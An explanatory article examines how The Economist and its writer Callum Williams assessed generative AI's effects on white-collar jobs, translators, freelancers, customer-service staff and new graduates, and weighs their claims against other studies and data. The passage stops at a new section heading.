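# Callum Williams on AI's effects on graduates, freelancers and exposed occupations

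## Who Callum Williams is and how The Economist tracks jobs at risk from AI

Callum Williams is senior economics writer at The Economist, a London-based weekly. He joined in 2014 and covers the labour market, political economy and housing, according to *Callum Williams*, the author page of his publisher, Hachette Book Group. He also wrote *The Classical School* (2020), a history of economic thought. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he and the paper have repeatedly examined whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or pictures, is already putting people out of work. In 2024 and 2025 they mostly concluded that the data did not show this, relying heavily on the paper's own statistic for the share of American jobs that are white-collar.

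The Economist does not sign its articles, so readers cannot normally tell which of its pieces on AI are Williams's. He has spoken about AI under his own name at least three times: in a March 2025 interview on Manifold, the podcast of the physicist and entrepreneur Steve Hsu; in a video about university posted that October; and on 14 May 2026 in The Economist's podcast episode *Fired alarm*, which compared predictions of an AI upheaval with labour-market history. In the summer of 2023 his colleague Arjun Ramani, the paper's global business and economics correspondent, also told readers of the newsletter *How AI fails* that he and Williams had written an article that week about why firms reorganise around a technology far more slowly than consumers adopt it.

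On Manifold, Williams said that his and the paper's writing on AI had "definitely been on the more bearish side of things". He was bearish about businesses, but he called the technology itself "completely amazing" and said he used it all the time. He argued that firms drive productivity growth and have become slow to take up inventions. He saw no effect yet on jobs or productivity, and found it odd that some economists at prestigious universities would not even discuss the slow take-up. He thought Tyler Cowen, an economist who now expects AI to speed up progress, was "way too bullish". Thinking aloud, he suggested that a language model requires less of its buyer than a tractor or an electrified factory once did, but that today's American firms are much larger and more bureaucratic than those that bought tractors.

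He also likened forecasts of an AI take-off to forecasts of Russia's economic collapse after it invaded Ukraine, which analysts kept pushing back by a year. The comparison is a fair criticism of the forecasters but weaker as evidence about AI, since a prediction that fails in 2023 and 2024 can still come true later.

### From AI exposure to the white-collar share

Many predictions about AI and work start from AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. In 2023 The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* drew on two studies of exposure. Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues estimated that around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Edward Felten of Princeton University and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure, and 14 of the 20 most exposed were teaching jobs.

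A job with a high score will not necessarily disappear. The Economist calculated from Eloundou's estimates that America would have a net loss of around 15% of its jobs if every job vanished once AI automated more than half its tasks. It thought this unlikely, partly because employers have been slow to automate in the past. The automatic telephone exchange dates from 1892, and the Bell System installed its first fully automated office in 1921. But the number of American operators kept growing until it peaked at about 350,000 in the mid-20th century, and the occupation did not mostly disappear until the 1980s. The Economist also argued that politics would slow automation further, because only the bravest government would replace teachers with AI.

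Exposure scores concern what could happen to jobs, so The Economist used employment records to see what had happened. *Generative AI is not yet killing jobs* (2023) introduced the white-collar share, which is the proportion of American workers in white-collar occupations, calculated from data on employment by occupation. The share would fall if AI were destroying office work while other employment held up. The Economist has described the white-collar group a little differently over time. In 2023 it mentioned back-office support, financial operations and copywriters, while by January 2026 it was listing management, professional, sales and office roles.

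The advantage of dividing by total employment is that a slump that hits all kinds of work equally doesn't change the white-collar share. But the share can change even when white-collar employment doesn't. If 60 of every 100 jobs are white-collar and hotels and restaurants cut ten workers, the share rises from 60% to about 67%. Something like this happened in the spring of 2020, as the 2023 article acknowledged. The share rose when service workers lost their jobs in the pandemic, and fell again as leisure and hospitality recovered.

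A bigger difficulty is that the group is so broad. Suppose an occupation that makes up 2% of all jobs loses a fifth of its workers. Even if they all moved to jobs outside white-collar work, the white-collar share would drop by only 0.4 of a percentage point, and growth among managers or engineers could easily hide that. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, make the same point about aggregate data: AI could be causing pockets of disruption that such figures do not readily reveal. A steady white-collar share is therefore decent evidence against a mass loss of office jobs, but it is a poor guide to what is happening to translators or call-centre staff.

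### What the share showed from 2023 to 2025

The first reading, in 2023, showed that the share had risen by half a percentage point in a year. The Economist called it "early days", noted that few firms were using generative AI at scale yet, and promised an update every few months.

A year later, in *What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?* (July 2024), the paper openly played down expectations. It reported that the white-collar share was a percentage point higher than before the pandemic. Unemployment across the rich world was below 5% and wages were growing strongly. Workers were not changing companies faster than usual, as they probably would if many jobs were disappearing. Output per employee in the median rich country was not growing. Another 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, reported that the share prices of the Western firms driving the boom had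 fallen by a tenth from their peak.

The most widely noticed reading appeared in *Why AI hasn't taken your job* (26 May 2025). The Economist first examined two popular warnings, a study linking automation to falling demand for translators and the higher unemployment among recent graduates. It then returned to its own measure and found that the share had "risen very slightly" over the previous year. Wage growth was still reasonably strong, which The Economist found hard to reconcile with falling demand for labour. It concluded that "for now there is no need to panic".

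The paper offered two explanations. One was that few firms used AI for serious work, despite their announcements; an official measure put the share below 10%. The other was that firms that did adopt AI kept their staff, because the tools helped people work faster without making them redundant.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If firms keep their staff after adopting AI, the calm could last as more of them adopt it. If firms have barely begun to adopt it, the calm is almost no evidence of how AI affects employment. The white-collar share looks the same in both cases. Williams had leaned towards slow adoption on Manifold two months earlier, and on that view the reassuring figures from 2025 apply mainly to that year.

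The Economist also changed its baseline, comparing the share with a year earlier in its 2023 and 2025 analyses but with the years before the pandemic in 2024. Neither comparison shows where the share would have been without AI. White-collar work has made up a growing share of employment for decades, so a very slight rise may already be a slowdown. By the paper's own later count, employment in management, professional, sales and office roles has more than doubled since the early 1980s, growing faster than American employment as a whole.

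Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* measured how the American labour market had changed since ChatGPT's launch. Like The Economist, it found little effect, with a similar proviso.

### The January 2026 article and its critic

In January 2026 The Economist went from reporting that AI had not yet eliminated office jobs to arguing that it would not. *Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026) offered a theory as well as data. It argued that most professional jobs are bundles of tasks. When computers took over the routine ones, people moved on to analysis and judgment, and cheaper services created new kinds of work. The Economist expected AI to follow the same course because current systems perform unevenly, and an AI that can do 95% of a task is not enough when the rest involves discretion.

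The Economist found that America had added roughly 3m white-collar jobs since late 2022, while blue-collar employment had stayed flat. Compared with three years before, there were 7% more software developers, 10% more radiologists and 21% more paralegals. Across more than 100 large white-collar occupations, employment had risen by 4% and real wages by 3%. The paper sorted these occupations into four groups by the tasks involved and tracked each group using six-month moving averages. Only routine back-office work had shrunk. The number of insurance-claims clerks had fallen by 13%, and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by 20%. The Economist corrected the article, which had first reported a 17% real pay rise for office and administrative workers. That figure was not adjusted for inflation, and the real rise was 9%.

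A reader who posts on the discussion forum LessWrong as tosummarise doubted The Economist's figure for paralegals and checked it against annual official figures from FRED, a public database of economic statistics. *Fact-checking an AI optimist article in The Economist* (February 2026) reports that the number of paralegals fell by 2.6% between 2022 and 2025. The Economist told the critic that it had used six-month averages of monthly household survey data. That may well explain the difference, but as the critic pointed out, if the choice of averaging can change a result by almost 25 percentage points, the data for that occupation are too noisy to support an argument.

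The critic also objected that the growth rates had no baseline. In every category the critic compared, jobs grew more slowly in 2022–25 than in 2016–19; in computer and mathematical occupations, growth fell from about 20.5% to 9.8%. The choice of occupations also looked selective. The number of project-management specialists grew by around 30%, but statisticians only created that category in 2018, so some of the growth may come from people whose job titles changed. The much larger business and financial group that includes them grew by less than 10%.

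The objection about noise is the hardest to answer, and The Economist's later figures support it. By September 2026 the paper put the rise in paralegals from 2023 to 2025 at about 11%, and the fall in secretaries and administrative assistants since January 2023 at roughly 15%. The periods differ slightly from those in January, so neither figure is a retraction, but numbers for single occupations that shift this much deserve little weight. The charge of selectivity is weaker, since the paper did report the occupations that shrank. As for the baseline, slower growth than in 2016–19 does undercut the word "won't" in the headline, but it has other possible causes, including technology firms' hiring spree during the pandemic, as tosummarise conceded.

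### A million new jobs, or 1.5 million missing ones

The Economist's tone changed during 2026. Its cover in May read *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, and it argued in the accompanying leader that the apocalypse was "not here yet" but that governments should put a safety net in place. By 4 September the headline was *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*.

In the September article The Economist estimated that AI had created around 1m American jobs, while employers had attributed roughly 200,000 lay-offs to AI since mid-2023. Two of its calculations add up to about 1m jobs. Five industries central to the data-centre boom, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had gained some 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends would suggest. The professional occupations closest to AI, such as software developers and data scientists, had added about 730,000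 above trend. The Economist acknowledged that AI had not created all the extra jobs in either group. It also cited Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, who had searched career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI and also arrived at about 1m.

If firms are cutting back by not hiring, lay-offs are the wrong figure to compare with that million. Levanon's own institute made this case in November, in a report with RAISE US, a group co-founded by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that the report found white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4m jobs. Its researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The September article did note that hiring in professional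 and business services was running about 10% below its 2015–19 average, and judged that the new jobs more than made up for weak hiring in back offices. But it did not estimate how many jobs employers never filled.

One count shows America gaining 3m white-collar jobs since late 2022, and another shows it losing 700,000 since April 2023. The counts seem to differ mostly because they cover different people. The Economist counts occupations. Levanon's "core white-collar employment" counts everyone who works in finance, information, and professional and business services, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), and the November figures fit that definition. The Economist therefore includes an accountant at a hospital but not a cleaner on a bank's payroll, while Levanon does the opposite. Office work may be shrinking at banks, software companies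 and consultancies even as it grows elsewhere. The industries Levanon counts hold about a fifth of American jobs and produce more than 40% of GDP, and their output has kept rising as their staff has shrunk, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

The report's best-known figure, a shortfall of 1.5m jobs, is also its least certain, because it depends on which period's growth is extended. The report used 2005–19, which includes the financial crisis. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon had used the faster growth of 2015–19, about 1.9% a year, and got roughly 3m. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on such a choice. It is an actual decline in industries that used to add jobs in most years outside recessions, and it is the strongest evidence so far against the paper's optimistic view of office work. It is unclear whether AI caused the decline,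 and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap.

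## Translators, writers, freelancers and customer-service staff

The white-collar share is too broad to show much about small occupations, so the argument over translators, freelance writers and call-centre staff depends on other evidence. Translators have competed with software the longest, and had done so for more than a decade when ChatGPT appeared. Google launched Translate in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010 and moved it to neural networks in 2016–17.

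### Translators

In *Why AI hasn't taken your job*, The Economist challenged a study that pundits were citing as evidence that AI was costing jobs. Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey of the University of Oxford had compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse after 2010 where people used Google Translate more. Frey later estimated the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023.

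Places that use Google Translate more may differ from others in ways that also affect translators, so the two researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the software but affects translators' jobs in no other way. The result held up, and they also ran placebo tests, which check whether the same method finds effects where there should be none. In *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025), they added that better machine translation had reduced demand for foreign-language skills in general. This finding came from job advertisements, so it doesn't depend on counts of translators.

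The Economist replied with one figure from official American data, which suggested that the number of people working in "interpretation, translation and the like" was 7% higher than a year before. That doesn't contradict the Oxford study, because the 28,000 jobs were never created, and an occupation can grow without them. But the study is also poor evidence for the pundits' claim that chatbots were putting people out of work in 2025, because it is about Google Translate and nearly all of the period it covers came before ChatGPT.

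The Economist did not name the series behind the 7% rise. It was probably the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that also produces the unemployment rate, because the newspaper used household-survey data for its occupation figures in January 2026 and the main alternative showed a fall. If so, the figure includes self-employed people, but it is also very noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* puts 101,000 interpreters and translators in the labour force, of whom 4.1% were unemployed. The survey covers about 60,000 households a month, roughly one in every 2,200, so a typical month would include only about 40 working interpreters and translators. A 7% rise amounts to about three people. Averaging several months reduces the noise, but not enough to make the figure strong evidence.

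An alternative measure, the Bureau's annual estimate of jobs, also includes the self-employed. The trade publication Slator reported it as 78,300 for 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. Over those two years the self-employed share fell from 32% to 28%. These shares imply about 53,000 employees in both years, and a fall in the number of self-employed from about 25,000 to 21,000. The percentages are rounded, but nearly all of the decline seems to have been among the self-employed.

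Other sources give different figures for translators' employment. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* shows the occupation growing by just 1% in total between 2018 and 2024. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?*, a 2024 piece by Greg Rosalsky of NPR, cites Census Bureau data showing an 11% rise between 2020 and 2023.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) found that the number of American interpreters and translators almost stopped growing around 2010, after rising steeply, and has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all US jobs is now almost 20% below its peak. These data cover only employees, and the Bureau's estimates imply little change in employees between 2023 and 2025, so much of the fall may have come before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The slowdown after 2010 is also less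 clear in the Bureau figures that Rosalsky used, in which jobs grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018.

The Financial Times also reported that, for the first time, translators' typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. The Bureau's median for interpreters and translators in May 2025 was $60,170, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Both can be right, because very high earners pull the economy-wide average far above the median. Neither figure covers freelancers.

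### How the number of translators can rise while the work gets worse

Much of the harm to translators has come from lower rates. Many agencies that used to pay freelancers to translate from scratch now run the text through software and pay them to correct the result, a job called machine translation post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it made the switch. At the lower rate, translators would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator, who handles legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

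The agencies expect correcting machine translations to be quick. Translators who do it carefully told the newspaper that it isn't, because they have to check the machine's version against the original. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people replace them. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a comparison with Taylorism, the practice of breaking skilled work into standard, closely monitored units that less expert workers can do.

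None of this has to reduce the number of translators. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market-research firm CSA, told Timothy B. Lee in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) that post-edited translation costs about 60% as much as conventional translation, and that many clients respond by having more text translated. If translators could translate twice as many words an hour and clients ordered two and a half times as many words, employment would rise by a quarter, even though translators would earn less per word.

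Something similar happened in the 2010s. Lee found that the number of American interpreters and translators rose by 19% between 2010 and 2021, while their median pay fell by 8% after inflation. Part of the fall may be due to lower-paid newcomers, who pull down the median even if nobody already in the occupation takes a pay cut. But translators who spoke to the Financial Times described cuts to their own rates.

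The official category also combines interpreters, who work with speech, and translators, who work with text. Slator's *How Mature is AI Interpreting* reports that text-translation firms had a difficult 2024, while several large American interpreting companies increased revenue by 11% to 30%. Federal civil-rights law requires some institutions, such as courts and schools, to provide language services, which supports demand for interpreters. The Economist's 7% could therefore consist entirely of interpreters.

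The household survey counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, so a freelance translator who has lost half her clients still counts as an employed translator.

### Freelancers and writers

Online marketplaces such as Upwork, where clients post small jobs and freelancers bid for them, can reveal that kind of loss because they record each transaction. The Financial Times cites the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute developed to track these platforms. New translation projects on the major marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. This figure has no comparison group, and clients may have been posting less work of every kind.

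Academic studies mostly deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much work changed for freelancers whose jobs AI can do, then subtract the change for similar freelancers whose jobs it can't. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) compared translators with construction designers, matching individuals in the two groups to get a sample of 2,276 workers. After ChatGPT's release, translators took on 9% fewer translation jobs than the comparison implied they would have without it. Construction design is an odd comparison for this period because rising interest rates hit building hard. But if higher rates also reduced construction-design work, the study would understate translators' losses.

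Google's move to neural translation in 2016–17 allows a cleaner test because it reached different languages at different times. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* compared translators on the same platform whose languages already had the better software with those whose languages did not. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), transactions for ordinary, factual translation fell by 13–20%, so freelance translators were losing work to AI about six years before ChatGPT.

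Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) studied how ChatGPT and the image generators DALL·E 2 and Midjourney affected freelancers on Upwork. They compared the employment histories of freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, with those in less affected ones. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the exposed group got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and a strong record on the platform did not protect them. These losses are modest, but they date from the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker than it is today.

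According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the unemployment rate among writers and authors was 8.5% in 2025, about twice the national rate of 4.3%. But work in the arts and media is often precarious, so a single year's rate isn't enough to tell whether AI contributed.

There are good reasons to expect AI to affect freelance platforms first. Each job is a separate purchase, so a client can try ChatGPT instead of posting the next one, without dismissing anyone or waiting for a contract to end. The tasks are short and self-contained, and most have text as both input and output. Payroll data miss these effects because freelancers are not on any firm's payroll. Many of the people affected live outside the United States. The Financial Times noted that workers in poorer countries gained a lot from the growth of online piecework in the 2010s and are now highly exposed to losing it.

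The same features make platforms a poor guide to how many employees will lose their jobs. An employer who automates a few of an employee's tasks still needs someone for the rest. Freelancers who lose work on one platform may find it elsewhere, but a study of that platform would still count a loss. The platform studies are good evidence that clients will replace people with AI when doing so is easy. They don't measure how often it is easy inside a company, a question Williams has discussed under his own name.

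### Customer service and the slow adopters

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company selling business software. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained most, at 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained little. The researchers suggested that the software spread the best agents' habits to everyone else.

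This fits The Economist's suggestion that AI helps people work faster without making them redundant, but doesn't establish it. If customer-service agents resolve 14% more problems an hour, a firm can handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer hours. Translation clients ordered more when the price fell, but customers are unlikely to have many more software problems just because the help desk is faster. A tool that brings novices' performance closer to experts' also makes experience worth less to an employer, as translators have already found.

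Steve Hsu, whose company sells AI for customer service, told Williams on Manifold in March 2025 that it could answer phones, sort out accounts and deliveries and take food orders about as well as a person, at less than a tenth of the hourly cost. He also admitted that few call centres were buying it. That admission is more credible than his claims about the AI's abilities, because he has an interest in praising his own product.

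Hsu attributed the difficulty to the call-centre managers who had to approve the AI, rather than to the technical work of installing it. Connecting the AI mostly means sending a call's data to the cloud instead of to an agent's headset, although call centres' other systems are often antiquated. The managers have spent 20 years learning to handle the problems that human staff bring, and expect to be fired if something goes badly wrong. Hsu was asking them to replace perhaps 80% of their staff with a system they did not understand. They resisted even when he offered to start with 1% of calls and send over the transcripts. The head of customer support at a large food-delivery company told Hsu that counterparts at older firms would take the meeting, because their finance chiefs had read about AI in The Economist, and then stall until they could retire.

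Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person who makes a decision does not share the gain it would bring the firm. He connected it with a broader fear of losses among Western companies. Hsu replied that founders building a support operation from scratch were much more willing to use AI. Williams concluded that if existing firms won't change, adoption depends on new firms replacing them, and said that Americans start fewer businesses than they did in the 1960s and 1970s.

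The idea also explains why freelancers were hit earlier. A client on Upwork pays for the job and keeps whatever AI saves, and no manager stands between them with a department to protect. Similarly, post-editing spread quickly because the agencies that cut the rates kept at least some of the savings.

Williams cited the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses as evidence that AI adoption was slow in general. The share of businesses using AI had risen from 4–5% in September 2023 to about 7% in early 2025. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to perhaps 12% or 13%, because large companies were more likely to use AI. Williams admitted that even he was surprised by how slow adoption had been.

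The survey is a good measure of how widely AI has spread, but a weak measure of its effect on call-centre jobs. The headline rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so a few of the large companies and outsourcing firms that employ many support agents could automate thousands of jobs without moving the national rate. Hsu also said that companies introducing AI often avoid discussing it because they don't want to be seen laying people off.

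In early 2025, Williams reasonably attributed the lack of visible job losses to slow adoption of AI. That explanation fits the period since then less well. The Economist's own figures from January 2026 showed routine back-office jobs shrinking, and Stanford researchers using payroll data have found falling employment among the youngest customer-service workers. Managers who won't replace experienced agents with software can still decide not to hire new trainees.

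## Why graduates were losing ground before ChatGPT

New graduates should be among the first to suffer if employers respond to AI by taking on fewer trainees. Their prospects had already worsened by the summer of 2025, but The Economist did not think AI was to blame. *Why today's graduates are screwed*, published on 16 June 2025, argued that young graduates across the West were losing their privileged position, and that the trends had "started before ChatGPT".

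Williams made the same case under his own name in *Is university worth it?* (2025), a video that the law firm Mishcon de Reya posted on 27 October. The video repeats many of the article's figures, its remark that it is tempting to blame AI, and its joke about students who still choose journalism. This overlap suggests that Williams wrote the June article, but he may have been presenting a script based on a colleague's work.

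The article began with a finding by Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, a consultancy, that Americans aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree now consistently had a higher unemployment rate than the country as a whole. In the European Union, the unemployment rate for young people with degrees was approaching the rate for everyone their age. Only 80% of Stanford's business-school graduates had a job three months after leaving in 2024, down from 91% in 2021.

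Traditional graduate employers also had fewer young staff. The number of 15-to-24-year-olds working in finance and insurance in the EU fell by 16% between 2009 and 2024, and the number of British twentysomethings in law and finance has fallen by 10% since 2016. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they are head counts, which also fall when there are fewer young people or when more of them stay in education, and because many 15-to-24-year-olds are too young to have a degree.

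### The graduate wage premium

The Economist also estimated the graduate wage premium, which is how much more the median graduate earns than the median worker who stopped at secondary school. Using New York Fed data on young Americans, it found the premium fell from 69% in 2015 to 50% in 2024. For every $100 the non-graduate earned, the graduate earned $169 in 2015 and $150 in 2024. The premium therefore fell by 19 percentage points, but graduates' relative pay fell by only about 11%.

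Graduates' pay need not have fallen. If it had stayed at 169 while non-graduates' pay rose from 100 to about 113, the premium would still have fallen to 50%. So a shrinking premium could mean graduates are doing worse or other workers are doing better, and only the first would suggest that AI was replacing graduates.

One of several causes the article discussed was that universities had admitted weaker students and taught them badly, so employers expected less of a degree. It cited a study in which many English students struggled to understand the opening of *Bleak House*, but gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. In 1980s America, the number of graduates and the graduate premium had both grown. The Economist also judged students at elite universities to be as clever as ever, though that is weak evidence about the average graduate.

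The article's main explanation was that non-graduates can now do work that once required a degree, especially work involving basic technology. Many people used to learn to use a computer at university, and now almost everyone has a smartphone. The article also said that graduate industries had struggled. Lawyers had less work because there were fewer mergers, and investment banks had been more cautious since the financial crisis of 2007–09. In the video, Williams said these industries' troubles were a more likely cause than AI.

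The Economist based its point about non-graduates on *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, two economists at the San Francisco Fed and a former colleague. They modelled American wages from 1961 to 2023 as a race between the supply of graduates and employers' demand for them. They estimated that firms had become more willing to switch between graduates and workers with only a high-school diploma. A 1% rise in graduates' relative pay would have led firms to cut the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by about 2.5% in 1961–96 and about 6% in 1997–2023.

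The researchers concluded that the premium had stopped growing mainly because demand for graduates had weakened, and that from about 2010 demand was pushing the premium down. Job postings fit this account. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that in 2010 there were 1.2 postings requiring a degree for every one that didn't, and by 2020 there were only 0.6. Bengali told McKay that she would not attribute the pattern specifically to AI, because it did not emerge in the past three or four years.

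This is good evidence that demand for graduates weakened before ChatGPT, but the paper explains a milder change than The Economist's 19-point fall. It covers full-time workers aged 25 to 64, whose premium was still about 71% in 2023 and had risen slightly since the pandemic. The steep fall was among young workers, and the paper does not explain why they did so much worse.

### Unemployed compared with whom?

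The article compared young American graduates with all workers, while Williams's video compared them with everyone their own age. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron calculated that in June 2025 unemployment was 4.6% for recent graduates, 4.2% for all workers and 7% for people aged 22 to 27 without a four-year degree. Recent graduates were therefore doing slightly worse than the average worker but much better than non-graduates their own age. Most workers are older and more experienced than new graduates, so comparing graduates with all workers partly measures the disadvantage of being young.

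Williams said that young American graduates' advantage over their age group had shrunk from about six percentage points in 2010 to one. But starting in 2010 makes the decline look larger, because the recession had just destroyed many jobs in construction and manufacturing, which employ a lot of non-graduates. Waldron found a smaller decline, with the gap between young graduates and young non-graduates averaging 3.8 points in 2006, 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in the first half of 2025.

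Even that decline may not mean that graduates were finding it harder to get work than their peers. The unemployment rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, so it falls when jobless people stop looking. Between 2006 and 2025, the share of young non-graduates working or looking for work fell from 78.5% to 75.9%, while the share of young graduates fell only from 86.3% to 85.5%. Waldron calculated that this difference could account for all the narrowing in the unemployment gap. The share of young people with a job was 10.6 percentage points higher among graduates than non-graduates in 2006, and 10.7 points higher in 2025.

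That is a serious objection to the article's claim that graduates are losing their privileges, at least when it comes to having a job, but it doesn't affect the evidence on pay.

### What a trend older than ChatGPT can prove

A decline that began before November 2022 must have had some cause other than generative AI, though AI may have added to it since then. The Economist's figures can't show whether it did, because most of them compare only two dates. A fall in the wage premium between 2015 and 2024 would look the same whether it had finished by 2019 or had mostly happened after 2022.

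A better test is whether the decline sped up after ChatGPT appeared, and Waldron's figures show no sign that it did. Young graduates' advantage over non-graduates shrank by about a tenth of a point a year between 2006 and 2019, then slightly more slowly, and was steady from 2023 to 2025. This makes a large effect of AI by mid-2025 unlikely. A small one is still possible, since an older cause may have faded just as AI began to have an effect.

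Recent graduates look worse off when compared with all workers. Olson reports in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that their unemployment rate overtook the overall rate in February 2019, before both ChatGPT and the pandemic. The gap grew in almost every year after that, and by early 2026 it was the widest on record, at 5.6% against 4.2%. The early start supports The Economist's claim that graduates were losing ground before ChatGPT, but the later widening still needs an explanation.

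### Remote work

The June article did not consider remote work, which has since become the main alternative to AI as an explanation for what happened after the pandemic. Junior workers' share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, as David Deming, a labour economist and dean of Harvard College, points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay in the newsletter Forked Lightning. He regards hiring a beginner as an investment, because beginners take up senior colleagues' time at first and make up for it later. Remote work makes beginners harder to train. It also lets firms recruit experienced people who live far away, which gives them less reason to train anyone.

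Deming relies on *The Broken Ladder*, in which Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243m new hires and 407m job advertisements in America, Britain, Canada and Australia. They wanted to separate the effects of AI and remote work, which is difficult because the two affect largely the same desk jobs. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a similar fall in junior hiring. When the researchers included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimated that by 2025, relative to hiring of construction carpenters, about one in 20 new hires for financial-analyst jobs had shifted from a junior to a senior worker.

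The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* argues that this comparison was unfair. Lambert and Schindler could observe remote work in job advertisements, but they measured AI by the tasks it could do in theory. When a regression includes two closely related measures, it tends to attribute the effects of both to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler had anticipated this, and their simulations suggested that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. But the simulations dealt with random errors, and the AI measure may be systematically wrong because firms don't necessarily use AI wherever it could do the work. The study therefore makes a strong case that remote work matters but a weaker one that AI doesn't, and Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI.

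*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) also found an effect of distance inside a Fortune 500 firm. People who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, which helped younger workers most. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it resumed hiring beginners, except on teams whose members worked in different places. Because the firm treated the two kinds of team differently at the same time, a general slowdown can't easily explain the pattern.

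The same researchers estimate that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment in America. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose modestly, from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for more experienced graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. Remote work would account for roughly 0.4 percentage points of the rise.

Remote work also spread too late to explain why demand for graduates weakened from about 2010, or why their unemployment rate overtook the national rate in 2019. It is a better explanation for the fall in junior hiring from 2022.

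Deming thinks remote work harmed beginners first, and then AI did. Working from home forced firms to record in tickets and shared documents what colleagues used to settle in person, and AI can work with those records. He notes that only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024, and suggests that May 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, is a better starting date than ChatGPT's release. If he is right, The Economist published its article about a month after the important change began, and no data available then could have shown the effect.

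### Graduates in 2026

Later figures have been mixed. The New York Fed put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.3% in the previous quarter, and found that 42.5% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that typically don't require a degree. *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs that don't require degrees* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the New York Fed's latest unemployment figure had fallen to 5.2%, while underemployment was still 42.5%.

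The Economic Policy Institute, an American think-tank, blames a general shortage of hiring. Its *A depressed hires rate is a major cause of labor market weakness* reports that the American hiring rate has fallen to levels last seen in 2013 and 2014. Fewer people are leaving their jobs, so fewer posts open up for beginners.

*What occupation data show about AI and the young college graduate workforce*, from the think-tank EPI, tests whether AI explains young graduates' weak job market. It scores occupations by AI exposure, with zero as the average. Young graduates' jobs score 1.00 and young non-graduates' jobs −0.61. If AI were driving the weakness, unemployment should have risen faster among graduates, but over the past two to three years it rose by a similar amount for both groups.

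The test is less convincing because EPI's own figures suggest that the two groups' conditions differed in other ways. Hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole, and it fell most in leisure and hospitality, which employs many non-graduates. If weak hiring were the whole explanation, graduates' unemployment should probably have risen less than non-graduates'. Something else, such as AI or remote work, may explain why it didn't.

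Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026 because that might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young non-graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase that summer. This supports The Economist's conclusion better than anything in the June 2025 article, because by 2026 AI was far more capable and more widely used.

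Even so, an average for all graduates, like the white-collar share, can hide changes in smaller groups. EPI calculates that about 10% of young graduates work in high-tech industries, so a rise of five percentage points in unemployment among them would add only about half a point to the rate for all young graduates.

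## Young workers in exposed jobs: AI or interest rates

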